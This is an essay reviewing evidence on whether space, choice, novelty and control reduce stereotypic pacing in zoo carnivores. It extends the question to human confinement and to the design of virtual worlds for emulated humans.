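Among carnivores, the best evidence on enclosure size comes from tigers. Faunalytics' *Enclosure Size On Distances Paced By Captive Tigers* summarises a study of 38 tigers in seven French zoos, in which tigers with larger enclosures paced much less. The French enclosures ranged from 21 m² to nearly 36,000 m², according to *Prevalence and determinants of stereotypic behaviours and physiological stress*, a study of tigers and leopards in Indian zoos. This range is far wider than in the elephant and dolphin surveys, but even the smallest wild tiger territories, at about 7 km², are nearly 200 times as large as the largest enclosure.

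The Indian study also found less stereotypic behaviour in larger enclosures, but tigers also did better if they had a pool, stones, the company of other tigers and keepers with a positive attitude towards them. Zoos that provide one of these things may well provide others, so it is difficult to tell which of them helped. *Welfare Implications for Tigers in Travelling Circuses*, a review, suggests that complexity may matter more than size. It cites a group of tigers in naturalistic enclosures that paced for only 0.43% of the time, compared with up to 24% in other studies.

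Tigers still pace when they have more room for part of the day. In *An Evaluation of Exercise Pen Use by Circus Tigers (Pathera tigris tigris)* (2015), the tigers had access to an exercise pen for almost 11 hours overnight and five and a half hours by day. They spent about three hours in it at night, pacing for 37 minutes, and just over two hours by day, pacing for 13 minutes. The pen may still have reduced their pacing overall, but these figures include no comparison with tigers that had no pen.

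Asiatic lionesses spent 24% of the day on stereotypic behaviour in a 230 m² enclosure at Whipsnade and 11% after moving to one of 1,395 m² at London Zoo. *Role of Personality in Behavioral Responses to New Environments* suggests the extra space may be part of the reason. The lioness that paced most continued to improve after the move, perhaps because she got used to the enclosure or because her training or enrichment changed. Most of the remaining pacing was along a fence.

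*Island Life* reports that abnormal behaviour also fell by 5.5% in two sun bears at Chester Zoo after they moved to a new exhibit. The bears foraged and moved about less, and rested more. Because inactivity can be a sign of poor welfare, the change is harder to interpret than a fall in pacing alone.

Changing an enclosure can also help without making it larger. In *The reduction of stereotypic pacing in tigers* (Miller, Bettinger and Mellen, 2008), blocking the tigers' view of their neighbours reduced pacing. Wild tigers live mostly alone, so a tiger that can always see another one may be trying to approach it or get away. For polar bears, however, a survey of zoos described in Faunalytics' *Individual and Environmental Factors Associated with Stereotypic Behavior (among Polar Bears)* linked less pacing to a view out of the exhibit and to larger groups.

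### An open door

Zoos often shut animals out of their indoor quarters while visitors are present. Opening the door is easy and adds only a small, familiar room, so researchers can use it to test the value of choice with little change in space or novelty.

In *Enclosure choice and well-being in giant pandas* (2005), Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues found that four pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine when they could move freely between the exhibit and their bedrooms. Their activity levels did not change. According to the British Psychological Society's *Choice and control for animals in captivity*, the pandas were calmer with the door open even when they chose to stay outside. This makes it unlikely that they benefited only from using the extra space.

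For *Issues of choice and control* (2006), Ross watched two sibling polar bears for six weeks without access to their indoor den, then for six weeks with free access. With access, they showed less stereotypic behaviour and played together more. A change in the weather or the number of visitors between the two periods could have contributed. Twenty years later, Miller and Machado still cite this trial as the evidence for giving polar bears access to off-exhibit areas.

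Both results fit the idea that animals need control over where they are. But an open door also lets them get away from noise and from being watched. A panda might be calmer outside because it knows it can hide. Researchers could separate these two explanations by giving animals a choice between two equally exposed areas.

### Linked enclosures and rotation

Some zoos connect exhibits with fenced trails or overhead passages that let animals travel between them. Carnivores that are itinerant in the wild tend to pace more in captivity, and linked exhibits resemble their natural way of life more closely than a single large yard does. Little research has tested whether linking exhibits helps. Smith, Snider and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a modern exhibit design on captive tiger welfare*, timed the behaviour of four tigers with one exhibit, with one exhibit and 19 m² of trail, and with two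 exhibits joined by 46 m² of trail. Each step added both space and places to go, so the study could not separate their effects.

Rotating animals between enclosures gives them variety but no control over when they move. Lukas, Hoff and Maple (2003), in *Gorilla behavior in response to systematic alternation between zoo enclosures*, found that gorillas used more of an exhibit and were more often visible during their first four days in it than later. They conclude that regular alternation can make gorillas more active. The result also suggests that the appeal of a new place fades within days, so a zoo would have to keep moving the animals to maintain the effect.

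*Activity-based exhibition of five mammalian species* (White, Houser and colleagues, 2003) describes a longer-running version, in which 12 animals of five species, including tigers, took turns in four exhibits. The researchers followed some of the animals for three years. The animals would have got to know all four exhibits in that time, but each could still carry the fresh scent of another species, which might interest a tiger more than the change of place.

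### Why enrichment reduces pacing but seldom ends it

Bandeli and colleagues noted that foraging enrichment cuts route-tracing by about half on average, so an animal that spent 30% of the day route-tracing would still spend 15% of it that way. The true reduction may be smaller, because zoos are more likely to publish trials that worked.

This average is also weak evidence about novelty or control, because most trials involved food. Veasey (2020), in *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*, reports that 79% of enrichment studies on land carnivores used food or artificial prey. Tigers have paced less after keepers gave them feeding boxes, hanging carcasses, new scents, or live fish and bones, without extra space. It is hard to tell which property of these items matters. Swaisgood, White and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of behavioral profiles among five enrichment items*,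 gave 14 giant pandas three objects to handle and two feeding devices. The five items prompted different behaviours but reduced stereotypic behaviour about equally.

Pacing may continue because the enclosure still lacks whatever the animal needs, or because it has become a habit that no longer depends on present conditions. Bandeli and colleagues write that established stereotypic behaviour is hard to eliminate without drugs such as fluoxetine (Prozac). Finch and colleagues suggest that older elephants at Whipsnade may never entirely lose habits they formed under earlier management. Earlier management cannot explain every case there, because one of the elephants with stereotypic behaviour was a male born in 2014.

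Predictable feeding can also sustain pacing. In the new Oregon habitat, Female 1 at first spent long periods near the gates, apparently waiting for keepers to bring food. Her repetitive behaviour there declined as she learned to find food for herself. Keepers had tried to speed up this learning by calling her to the feeders, but this may have slowed it by strengthening her association between people and food.

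Before-and-after studies are hard to interpret because pacing can persist after an enclosure improves. An old tiger may still pace in an enclosure good enough to prevent a cub from starting, so a study of adults could underestimate the enclosure's value. Researchers would need to compare animals raised in different enclosures from birth, which takes years and more animals than one zoo usually has.

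### An expert panel on the Amur tiger

Veasey instead asked experts what tigers need. Amur tigers live mainly in the Russian Far East and can range over more than 2,500 km². In 2018, Korkeasaari Zoo in Helsinki was planning a new tiger habitat and hosted a two-day meeting of 12 panellists. They came from three zoos with Amur tigers, a conservation group working with wild tigers and an animal welfare organisation.

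The panel scored 26 behaviours and mental processes from 1 to 5 on up to 12 criteria. Seven criteria concerned life in the wild, such as how much a behaviour contributes to survival and how much time and energy it takes. Three concerned how innate the behaviour is and what motivates it. The last two concerned how much captive animals benefit from performing it and how much they are harmed if they can't. Panellists could answer "unknown", and a formula combined the remaining scores into one number.

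| Behaviour or mental process | Score |
|---|---|
| Foraging (searching for food) | 87.0 |
| Walking | 83.0 |
| Exploring | 79.8 |
| Chasing prey | 79.0 |
| Maintaining and marking a territory | 78.6 |
| Making choices | 78.0 |
| Killing prey | 77.2 |
| Learning | 76.8 |
| Problem solving | 70.7 |
| Swimming | 40.6 |
| Bathing | 25.1 |

Apart from suckling in cubs, foraging ranked highest, just ahead of sleeping, eating and drinking. Veasey argues that small enclosures harm tigers mainly by removing opportunities to explore, make decisions and search for things. Lack of room to walk seems a less likely cause, since one study recorded captive tigers covering up to 19 km in six hours, while wild Amur tigers averaged 13.5 km a day.

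Veasey therefore concludes that it is not yet clear whether zoos can ever fully meet the needs of such wide-ranging animals, but he thinks that within a typical zoo, using the space better would help more than slightly enlarging it. He proposes a maze of planted paths with electronic gates that change the available routes. A tiger might choose a 2 km journey to a resting platform or a 4 km journey to water, and scents along the way would help it learn the routes. The maze would still need a large enclosure, and Veasey presents it as an untried idea.

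The ranking is a useful summary of informed opinion, but weak evidence of what tigers need. The formula gives higher scores to behaviours that take up a lot of time and energy in the wild, so walking was almost bound to score well, even if a well-fed tiger would be content without it. The foraging category included walking, navigating and making decisions, so its high score does not show which of these matters.

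On the first day, the panellists heard a summary of studies on captive tigers, so their agreement that ranging matters adds little to the evidence from those studies. Veasey acknowledges that experts on wild tigers were under-represented. He treats hunting and mental stimulation as equally important because their average scores did not differ significantly, but the test compared only five items of each kind and could easily have missed a real difference.

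### What the trials have separated

Control has come closest to being tested alone, in the trials that opened a door for four pandas and two polar bears. Those trials largely separated control from space and novelty, but not from the chance to hide. The San Diego trial separated space from the distribution of food, but its main result was walking distance, while the Dallas comparison linked lower stereotypic behaviour to a yard that was both large and complex. Rotation separates novelty from control in principle, but the clearest result, in gorillas, concerns activity and use of the exhibit. None of the trials has separated challenge from novelty or from the food that usually comes with it. It is therefore unknown whether enlarging a wide-ranging carnivore's enclosure, without otherwise changing it, would reduce pacing as much as adding choice, variety or challenge to the existing space.

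## How people fare when their range is restricted

Unlike tigers, people can say whether they miss space, variety or control when they are confined. Humans also have a wide-ranging past, since hunter-gatherers find their food over areas as large as some carnivores' home ranges. If such a past makes a species do badly in confinement, people in small spaces should do badly even with good company and plenty to do.

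### How far hunter-gatherers range

Marlowe (2005), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, compiled records of 478 foraging societies. Few anthropologists had measured home ranges, so he estimated them by dividing each language group's land by its number of local bands. If a group had 20 bands on 3,500 km², for example, each band would have 175 km². This method gives a minimum estimate, because neighbouring bands use some of the same land.

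Marlowe left out peoples of cold climates and those who hunted on horseback, since neither resembled early modern humans in Africa. The remaining societies had a median area of 175 km² per band, ranging from 22 to 4,500 km². The median for all societies was 426 km². In the same article, he gives areas of 12.5 km² for chimpanzees, 200 km² for lions and 1,700 km² for African wild dogs.

The best data on daily distance come from the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. *Gendered movement ecology and landscape use in Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Wood, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports 2,078 days of satellite tracking from 179 people in camps that got at least 90% of their calories from wild food. Women walked an average of 7.6 km a day and men 12.9 km. Men go further because game and honey are scarcer than the plants that women gather. Marlowe's averages, from a handful of societies,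 are slightly higher, at 9.5 km for women and 14.1 km for men.

Hunter-gatherers also move camp, a median of seven times a year in Marlowe's warm-climate societies. Hamilton, Lobo and colleagues (2016), in *The ecological and evolutionary energetics of hunter‐gatherer residential mobility*, found that these moves total an average of about 158 or 174 km a year, depending on the dataset. An adult who walks 11 km a day covers about 4,000 km a year, so moving camp accounts for about 4% of the walking. But it determines most of the area that people use over a year, because each move gives them new land around the camp.

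### The DD:AD ratio for humans

The DD:AD ratio, which predicted route-tracing in carnivores, compares daily travel with the size of the home range. A circular home range of 175 km² has a circumference of 46.9 km, so a person who walks 10 km a day has a ratio of 10 ÷ 46.9, or about 0.21. This puts humans between the American mink, at 0.36, and the wolf, at 0.08. The human ratio depends heavily on the home-range area used.

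| Area | Where the figure comes from | DD:AD at 10 km a day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 km² | smallest in Marlowe's warm-climate sample | 0.60 |
| 175 km² | median of that sample | 0.21 |
| 426 km² | median of all his societies | 0.14 |
| 4,500 km² | largest in the warm-climate sample | 0.04 |
| 7,854 km² | model of Ice Age Western Europe | 0.03 |

The last area comes from *Habitat suitability and the genetic structure of human populations*, which assumes that people moved within 50 km of a central point. That area is consistent with the territories of recent hunter-gatherers who relied heavily on meat. Depending on the society, humans could rank as less mobile than a mink or as mobile as a giant panda.

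Using the wrong kind of area would also distort the ratio. Wood and colleagues calculated the area the Hadza walked across, which was only about half a square kilometre for men and boys after five days. This is far smaller than a home range because it leaves out the land between the paths. An area based on lifetime travel would be too large. *Population interconnectivity over the past 120,000 years explains distribution and diversity* cites a median distance of 34.5 km between the homes of Aka foragers in Central Africa and the places they had visited at least once in their lives. A circle with that radius would cover about 3,700 km², but nobody would use all of it in one year.

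Even an exact ratio would not predict how people cope with confinement. The carnivore result comes from a different order of mammals and may not hold even for other primates. The ratio is also meaningless for many people today, because a single flight can enlarge a person's annual range a thousandfold without changing how they spend an ordinary day.

The number of camp moves is more informative. Most hunter-gatherers relocate every few weeks, so they are itinerant whatever their ratio.

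That does not make relocation a behavioural need. Hamilton and colleagues argue that moving camp takes so much time and energy that people do it as little as their surroundings allow. They point out that foragers on coasts with abundant, predictable food often hardly move. *Physiography, foraging mobility, and the first peopling of Sahul* mentions Aboriginal Australians who accepted very little food and foraged up to 15 km from camp rather than leave a secure water source. This suggests that people relocate mainly to find food and water. They may also enjoy the change, since a demanding activity can be rewarding, but none of these records measures how foragers felt, whether they were settled or mobile.

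### Living well within a small area

Most people now live without hunting, gathering or moving camp. Wood and colleagues cite a satellite-tracking study in Pretoria, South Africa, in which women walked 2.9 km a day and men 3.9 km. Smartphone users in 111 countries took fewer than half as many steps as the Hadza. Many people who live this way say they are satisfied with their lives, and some monks and nuns choose to spend decades within one enclosure. The contentment of people in cities and villages suggests that humans don't need to range over 175 km² to feel well.

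Settled people with small ranges can walk as much as hunter-gatherers. In an Old Order Amish farming community in Canada, women averaged 14,196 steps a day and men 18,425, compared with 10,888 and 18,476 among the Hadza. Daily distance is therefore a poor measure of access to new places in people, as it is in zoo elephants.

Hunter-gatherers spend much of the day at home. *Beyond the here and now* (Wood, Raichlen and colleagues, 2024) compared the Hadza with a troop of olive baboons in Kenya. Adults of the two species travelled almost the same distance each day, about 11 km. But the Hadza spent half their recorded time within 88 m of where they started the day, usually their own hearth, while the equivalent distance for the baboons was 679 m. The Hadza also went further, up to 12.8 km from the starting point, while no baboon went beyond 2.1 km.

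The two species also differed in how much individuals' daily ranges overlapped. Of the ground that either member of a typical pair visited in a day, both visited 35% among baboons and 4% among the Hadza. Hadza men and women come back to camp having seen places that the others have not, and often tell each other about promising plants or signs of game. Wood and colleagues suggest that this way of life helped to make language useful, because language lets people discuss things that are out of sight.

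Culture may therefore replace some of what travel provides. A conversation, novel or film can bring new information and problems to someone who stays at home, as can a varied social life. But hearing about a place may not satisfy an urge to go there, and the comparison with baboons did not test this. City dwellers can also usually leave when they want to, so their contentment shows that people can be happy with a small daily range they have largely chosen, but not that they would be happy if they were unable to go further.

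### Variety of location and mood

In a 2020 study, Aaron Heller, Catherine Hartley and colleagues tested whether people feel better on days when they visit more varied places. They tracked the phones of people in New York and Miami for up to four months and asked them by text message how they felt. The study had 132 participants according to the paper, but 122 according to the University of Miami's *Variety may be the spice to pandemic life* (2020).

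The researchers measured variety by what they call roaming entropy, which is based on the sum −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the day spent in each place. The score rises when a person visits more places or divides their time more evenly among them. Someone who spends 22 hours at home and one hour in each of two other places scores about a third as much as someone who spends eight hours in each of three places.

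The formula does not include the distance between places, so three places 500 m apart give the same score as three places 50 km apart, as long as they are separate places on the map. The study therefore measures the variety of places a person visits, not the size of their range.

People reported more positive feelings on days with higher roaming entropy, according to the online magazine Inverse. They also felt better on days when they visited more new places, and when those places differed more in features such as the residents' employment and ethnicity. Hartley said in an interview that appears in Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* that people who felt good one day tended to have more varied experiences the next, and that people who had varied experiences tended to feel good the next day too.

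This timing makes it less likely that good moods are the whole explanation, but the study did not assign anyone to go out or stay in. A free day or a visit to friends might both improve mood and increase variety. The participants had smartphones, and presumably plenty of entertainment, yet variety of location was still linked to how they felt. If the link is causal, media and social life do not completely replace going out. The researchers thought that even taking a different route to the shops might help, which would not require a larger range.

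### Crews in Antarctica and on a simulated flight to Mars

Studies of confined people deal with much harsher restrictions. In each of the three best-known settings, people lose more than space.

| | Space | Company | Variety | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter | a station, with some access to the outdoors | a small, fixed crew | little, with weeks or months of darkness at many stations | volunteers, but seldom able to leave before spring |
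| Mars simulation | sealed modules | five other men | little, with fixed routines | volunteers who could withdraw |
| Solitary confinement | a cell, with brief exercise periods | almost none | very little | almost none |

Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues interviewed 313 people who had spent a winter at two American stations in Antarctica during the 1990s. They reported in 2004 that about 5% had a psychiatric disorder by the end of the winter. Poor sleep, irritability and low mood are more common. Stations screen their staff beforehand, so other people might do worse.

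In 2019, Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a possible effect on the brain in nine people who spent 14 months at Germany's Neumayer III station. After the expedition, the crew's dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, was about 7% smaller than in a comparison group. This is closer to direct evidence than anything available for elephants or dolphins, though the sample was tiny. It is weak evidence about lack of space, because the crew had a vast ice shelf outside. They saw the same few people and the same white landscape for months, so monotony and isolation could explain the change at least as well as the size of the station.

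In a simulated flight to Mars, six men lived in sealed modules in Moscow for 520 days, from June 2010 to November 2011. The modules had a total volume of 550 m³. Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked the men's mood, sleep and alertness, and published the results in *PLOS ONE* in 2014. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and another developed lasting insomnia. Two others showed no disturbed behaviour and reported no distress. The crew reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other.

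All six men had the same living space, so its size cannot explain why some coped so much better than others. The size may still have made life harder for all of them, but testing this would require a second crew with the same routine in a larger habitat. The conflicts with mission control suggest that lack of control was one source of strain.

In an earlier paper on the same crew, Basner and colleagues reported that as the months passed, the men moved less while awake and slept and rested more. This resembles the inactivity of some mice in barren cages more than the pacing of a polar bear. It could indicate low mood, or the men may have had less to do.

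### Solitary confinement

The United Nations defines solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. The definition does not mention cell size, so it would cover a prisoner alone in a large cell but might not cover two prisoners locked in a small cell together.

In a 2014 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Fatos Kaba and colleagues examined nearly 245,000 admissions to New York City jails between 2010 and early 2013. They found that 7.3% of the admissions included any solitary confinement, but these accounted for 53.3% of acts of self-harm. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as serious mental illness, age and length of stay, people who had been in solitary were about 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves as those who had not.

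Some of this difference probably reflects who is put in solitary. Jails use it to punish people who break rules, some of whom may already have been in distress. Prisoners may also harm themselves to get moved out of solitary. Such self-harm would still be evidence of how badly they want to leave, but a poor measure of mental illness caused by the cell.

A study in Colorado found less damage. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed about 250 male prisoners for a year, some in long-term segregation and others in ordinary prisons or a psychiatric unit. Those in segregation did not get worse relative to the others. Critics such as the psychologist Craig Haney objected that some men in the comparison groups had also spent time in isolation, which could have hidden a difference. The study also relied mainly on questionnaires, which prisoners may not have answered candidly.

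These studies give good reason to think that solitary confinement harms many prisoners, but not that the small cell is the main cause. Six men who lived in sealed modules for 17 months lost most of their space but kept their companions, their work and the right to withdraw, all of which prisoners in solitary lose. The difference in outcomes fits the view that company and control matter more than space, although researchers had selected the six men for their ability to cope. A fairer study would compare similar prisoners who had cells of different sizes but the same company, activities and time outside.

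### Spacious and constrained virtual rooms

Virtual reality makes it much easier to vary space separately, because a large virtual room takes little more work to build than a small one. Eugy Han and colleagues at Stanford University ran a virtual reality experiment with students on a ten-week course. The students met in small groups, wearing headsets, for about 30 minutes once a week for eight weeks. The analysis covered 137 students in 24 groups.

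The researchers built 192 settings, one for each meeting of each group. Half were spacious and half constrained, and each half included both indoor settings and outdoor ones with natural features. Stanford University's *New Stanford study shows choices of virtual environments and avatars can promote* mentions cramped train carriages, walled gardens, huge arenas and open fields. Every group met twice in each of the four kinds of setting. On average, the spacious settings had nearly 19 times as much room to move as the constrained ones.

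The table shows how ratings changed. Strictly speaking, the first column of effects applies only indoors and the second only in constrained settings, because the statistical model allowed space and nature to influence each other's effects.

| Rating and scale | More space | Outdoors with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Restorativeness, 1–5 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Enjoyment, 1–5 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Pleasure, 1–9 | +0.28 | no clear effect |
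| Arousal, 1–9 | +0.31 | no clear effect |
| Sense of being in the place, 1–5 | +0.13 | no clear effect |
| Sense of being with others, 1–5 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Restorativeness means how much a setting offered a break from routine. Students in spacious settings also felt more like a group, rated the settings as more realistic, and moved their heads more in time with one another. All these effects are small. After a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, the effects of space on restorativeness, enjoyment and head movement remain significant, but those on pleasure and arousal do not.

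More space made indoor meetings more enjoyable but had no such effect outdoors, so the benefits of space and nature were not additive. Indoors, average enjoyment was 2.93 in constrained settings and 3.11 in spacious ones. Outdoors, it was 3.09 in constrained settings and 3.06 in spacious ones. The researchers suggest that people like a wide view but also want shelter, which an open field lacks. They also mention that scenes with many trees tended to lag and look blocky, which may explain the result.

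The experiment did not fully separate the effects of nature and space either. The outdoor settings had on average more than seven times as much space as the indoor ones, which could account for part of the apparent benefit of nature.

Over the eight weeks of this experiment, enjoyment ratings fell by about 0.06 points a week and restorativeness ratings also fell, although Stanford University reports that the benefits grew with time. The total drop in enjoyment was more than twice as large as the effect of a spacious room. The discussion topics changed each week, so the fall may have had nothing to do with the settings.

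Each student spent about four hours in these settings in total and could take off the headset and go home, whereas a prisoner or a zoo animal has to live with whatever its surroundings lack. Every meeting took place somewhere new, so the students never had time to tire of a place or grow attached to it. A spacious hall may be pleasant for half an hour and dull after a month, while a small house may become more comfortable as its occupant gets to know it. To learn which effect matters more over years, researchers would need people to live in the same virtual place for much longer, with some of them free to move when they chose.

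## Would emulated humans need a world on the scale of their ancestors' landscapes?

Unlike the students in the Stanford experiment, an emulated person might have nowhere else to live, so a cramped or dull virtual world could affect them for years.

Engineers would create an emulated human by whole brain emulation. They would preserve a person's brain, cut it into very thin slices, scan them in enough detail to see which neurons connect, and build a computer model from the scans. This would destroy the original brain. If the model were accurate enough, its neurons would affect one another as the originals had, and it would remember, decide and perhaps feel as that person did.

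*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which matches a brain's output without necessarily reproducing what causes it. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would either remember or say that it did not.

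The same difference affects how seriously to take a complaint about confinement. A model trained on a traveller's diary might write that it longs for the open road because the traveller often wrote this. An emulation of the traveller would write it for the traveller's own reasons, so its complaint would be much better evidence of a real longing.

### Why an emulated brain needs a body and surroundings

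Large parts of the human brain process sensation and control movement, and no clear boundary separates them from the parts involved in planning and abstract thought. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) conclude in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that an uploaded person would still need a body, though it might not look human. Software could simulate the body and its surroundings, or the emulation could control a robot in the physical world.

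An experiment with a simulated fruit fly shows how much behaviour can depend on sensory feedback. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord, and connected it to a simulated body. The simulated fly navigated around obstacles to 95% of 32 odour sources. When the researchers replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached only 2%.

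An emulated person would therefore need something to see, touch and act on, but a furnished room might provide enough of that. The need for a body doesn't set a minimum size for the world around it. An emulated person with a robot body could also travel through the physical world, so the size of virtual worlds matters mainly for those without a robot body.

### Brain emulation in 2026

The fly network of October 2026 does not meet the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation. For example, it represents each neuron as a single point, while they require models that divide neurons into compartments. By 2025, researchers had mapped only about 1 mm³ of human brain tissue, less than a millionth of the brain, in enough detail to see synapses. They had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it.

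*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, though AI could speed up the research.

In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build what it calls a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. This imaging doesn't show individual neurons, so the result would be closer to a simulation than an emulation.

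### Sandberg's principle of analogy

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is that people should assume an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original has, and treat it as they ought to treat the original.

Pinching the tail of an emulated mouse would then be wrong for the same reason as pinching a real one. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that nobody is likely to prove whether software can suffer, so it is better to be safe than sorry. Evidence could overturn the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he suggests that an emulation whose electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's would probably not be a close copy.

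His concern extends beyond pain. A press release about the paper, Cision's *Can software suffer?*, includes the question of how to guarantee emulations a good quality of life. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk he gave in New York, mentions that online virtual worlds like Second Life might be too boring and need scaling up. Ars Technica lists "a blindingly monotonous environment" among the problems he considers.

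These are the reporters' words, so they do not show how important Sandberg thought the problem was. "Scaling up" could mean more detail or variety rather than more area. The Live Science and BioEdge accounts of his work mention neither the size nor the dullness of virtual worlds. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics aside, and Linssen and Lemmens focus on bodies and the fear of death.

The principle means treating emulated humans as people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza support this in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, arguing that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, running on a computer does not directly affect a person's moral status.

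But treating emulated people as people does not require giving them a hunter-gatherer's range. Few would think a city dweller with a small flat and a short commute is wronged by having less than 175 km² to roam, but most would object to locking an innocent person in a pleasant village for life. The principle therefore gives more support to a right to leave than to a minimum area.

### The argument from captive animals

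The research on zoo animals suggests a more specific argument for large virtual worlds:

1. A faithful emulation of a human keeps the motives that humans evolved.
2. Some species suffer when captivity prevents them from ranging.
3. Humans resemble those species in the way that makes them suffer.
4. A small virtual world would therefore harm emulated humans.

The first premise is almost true by definition, because an emulation that reproduced the causes of a person's behaviour would also reproduce the person's motives. Early emulations may be less faithful. Most current brain models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond and strongly affect motivation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect developers to trade accuracy against the cost of collecting data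 and running the model. A cheaper, less accurate emulation might feel more or less restless than the original person.

If hunter-gatherers move camp mainly because food runs short, an emulated person who never goes hungry might seldom feel an urge to move, even if their motives were copied faithfully.

Some evidence supports the second premise, but it comes mostly from one order of mammals. The link between home range and route-tracing suggests that captivity is harder on wide-ranging carnivores, but it doesn't suggest that they miss ranging itself. They may miss choosing where to go, or finding something new when they get there.

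That uncertainty makes the third premise hard to assess, because nobody knows which resemblance matters. If range size matters, hunter-gatherers resemble wide-ranging carnivores, but many settled people seem content in a tiny fraction of that area. If what matters is an urge to relocate even when food is plentiful, there is no good evidence that humans have that urge. If it is a need for control and variety, humans probably share it, but a small world could meet that need.

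The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a world in which people had no choices and nothing changed would probably harm them, whatever its size. A world would need some minimum size to offer much choice or variety, but that minimum may be far smaller than an ancestral range.

The case is stronger for an emulated polar bear because it does not need the third premise, as polar bears already pace in zoos. If Sandberg's principle is right, anyone who ran the emulation would owe it whatever a captive polar bear needs, and could not use a shortage of land as an excuse.

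Emulation would also allow a better experiment than any zoo can run. Researchers could place copies of one consenting person in worlds that differed only in size and ask each copy how it felt. The copies would start with the same brain and memories, so initial differences in either could not explain different answers. Consent before copying would not be enough, because a copy that found its world unbearable would need a way to withdraw.

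### Four standards for a virtual world

Designers could judge a virtual world by its area, the choice of places in it, how much novelty it keeps providing, or whether people can leave.

| Standard | What it would require | Best evidence for it | How a world could meet it and still be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area equal to an ancestral range | about 175 km², though societies vary widely | home range predicts route-tracing in carnivores | the land is empty |
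| A choice of distinct places | several linked places with different uses | pandas and polar bears did better with an open door | the places never change |
| Continuing novelty | new places, people or problems over many years | people felt better on days with more varied locations | the operator controls every change |
| Freedom to leave | another world or a robot body to move to | solitary prisoners, who cannot leave, often do badly | the alternatives are no better |

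The area standard is less exact than it looks, and each ancestral range supported a whole band, not one person. An emulated band could also share one landscape, and its members would give one another company and news.

Studies of individual animals and people better support choice and novelty, but none of them measures how many places or how much change a person would need over decades. The evidence for freedom to leave is also indirect, because prisoners in solitary confinement lose much more than that freedom. The better argument for it is that a world that suits one person may bore or overwhelm another, and someone who can leave does not have to rely on the designer's guess about what will suit them.

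That freedom depends on who controls the alternatives. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, discusses the power of an emulation's creators, not the size of its world. In his account, a person is extremely vulnerable to the sole provider of something they need if that provider may withhold it at will. An emulation would depend in this way on whoever ran it, for its surroundings as well as its survival. Having more independent providers reduces the vulnerability, which is one reason he prefers competing institutions to a single central one.

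A right to move between providers would still be hard to enforce. Moving software usually means copying it and then deleting the original. If the first operator did not delete the original, one version of the person would wake up in the new world while another remained in the old one.

### A large plain and ten small places

Suppose an operator offers an emulated woman a choice between two worlds. The first is a circular plain of 175 km², covered in identical grass, with one hut at the centre. The second has ten places, each 200 m square, including a wood with a stream, a workshop, a harbour town and a library. Each place has doors to three others. The ten places together cover 0.4 km², less than 1/400 of the plain's area.

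On the plain, she could walk 10 km a day, as hunter-gatherers do, and get from the hut to the edge in under a day, but she would find the same grass there. In the second world, walking 10 km within one place would take 12.5 laps around its edge, but she could reach somewhere with different things to do in a few minutes.

Roaming entropy, the measure of variety from the study in New York and Miami, could rank these worlds the wrong way round. If a map counted every 200 m square as a separate place, a 10 km walk across the plain could pass through 50 of them. Equal time in each would give a score of ln 50, or 3.9, while equal time in four of the ten small places would give ln 4, or 1.4. The formula works reasonably well in a city because different locations there usually offer different things, which is not true of a uniform plain.

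The ten places would not stay interesting for ever. If she took a month to get to know each one, she would know them all in ten months. Designers could then replace one place every month, so she would have nine familiar places and one new one. After fifty years they would have built 600 replacements covering 24 km², only about a seventh of the area of the plain.

Her choice between the worlds is less obvious than the comparison makes it look. Ten walled places might feel cramped, and she might enjoy an open horizon even if nothing lay beyond it. In the Stanford experiment, students enjoyed spacious indoor settings slightly more than constrained ones. A distant view from each place might provide some of that pleasure, but hills she could never reach might also frustrate her. The second world would also be poor if the operator decided which door she used each day, as keepers do when they rotate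 a zoo animal between enclosures.

### Editing the wish to roam

An operator could avoid the question of space by changing the emulated person instead of enlarging their world. Sandberg has suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. An engineer might also be able to reduce restlessness if it came from an identifiable part of the brain. Linssen and Lemmens's account of the brain gives some reason to doubt that this would be easy, because if functions are closely integrated, an edit that stopped someone wanting to explore might also weaken their curiosity or their ability to plan.

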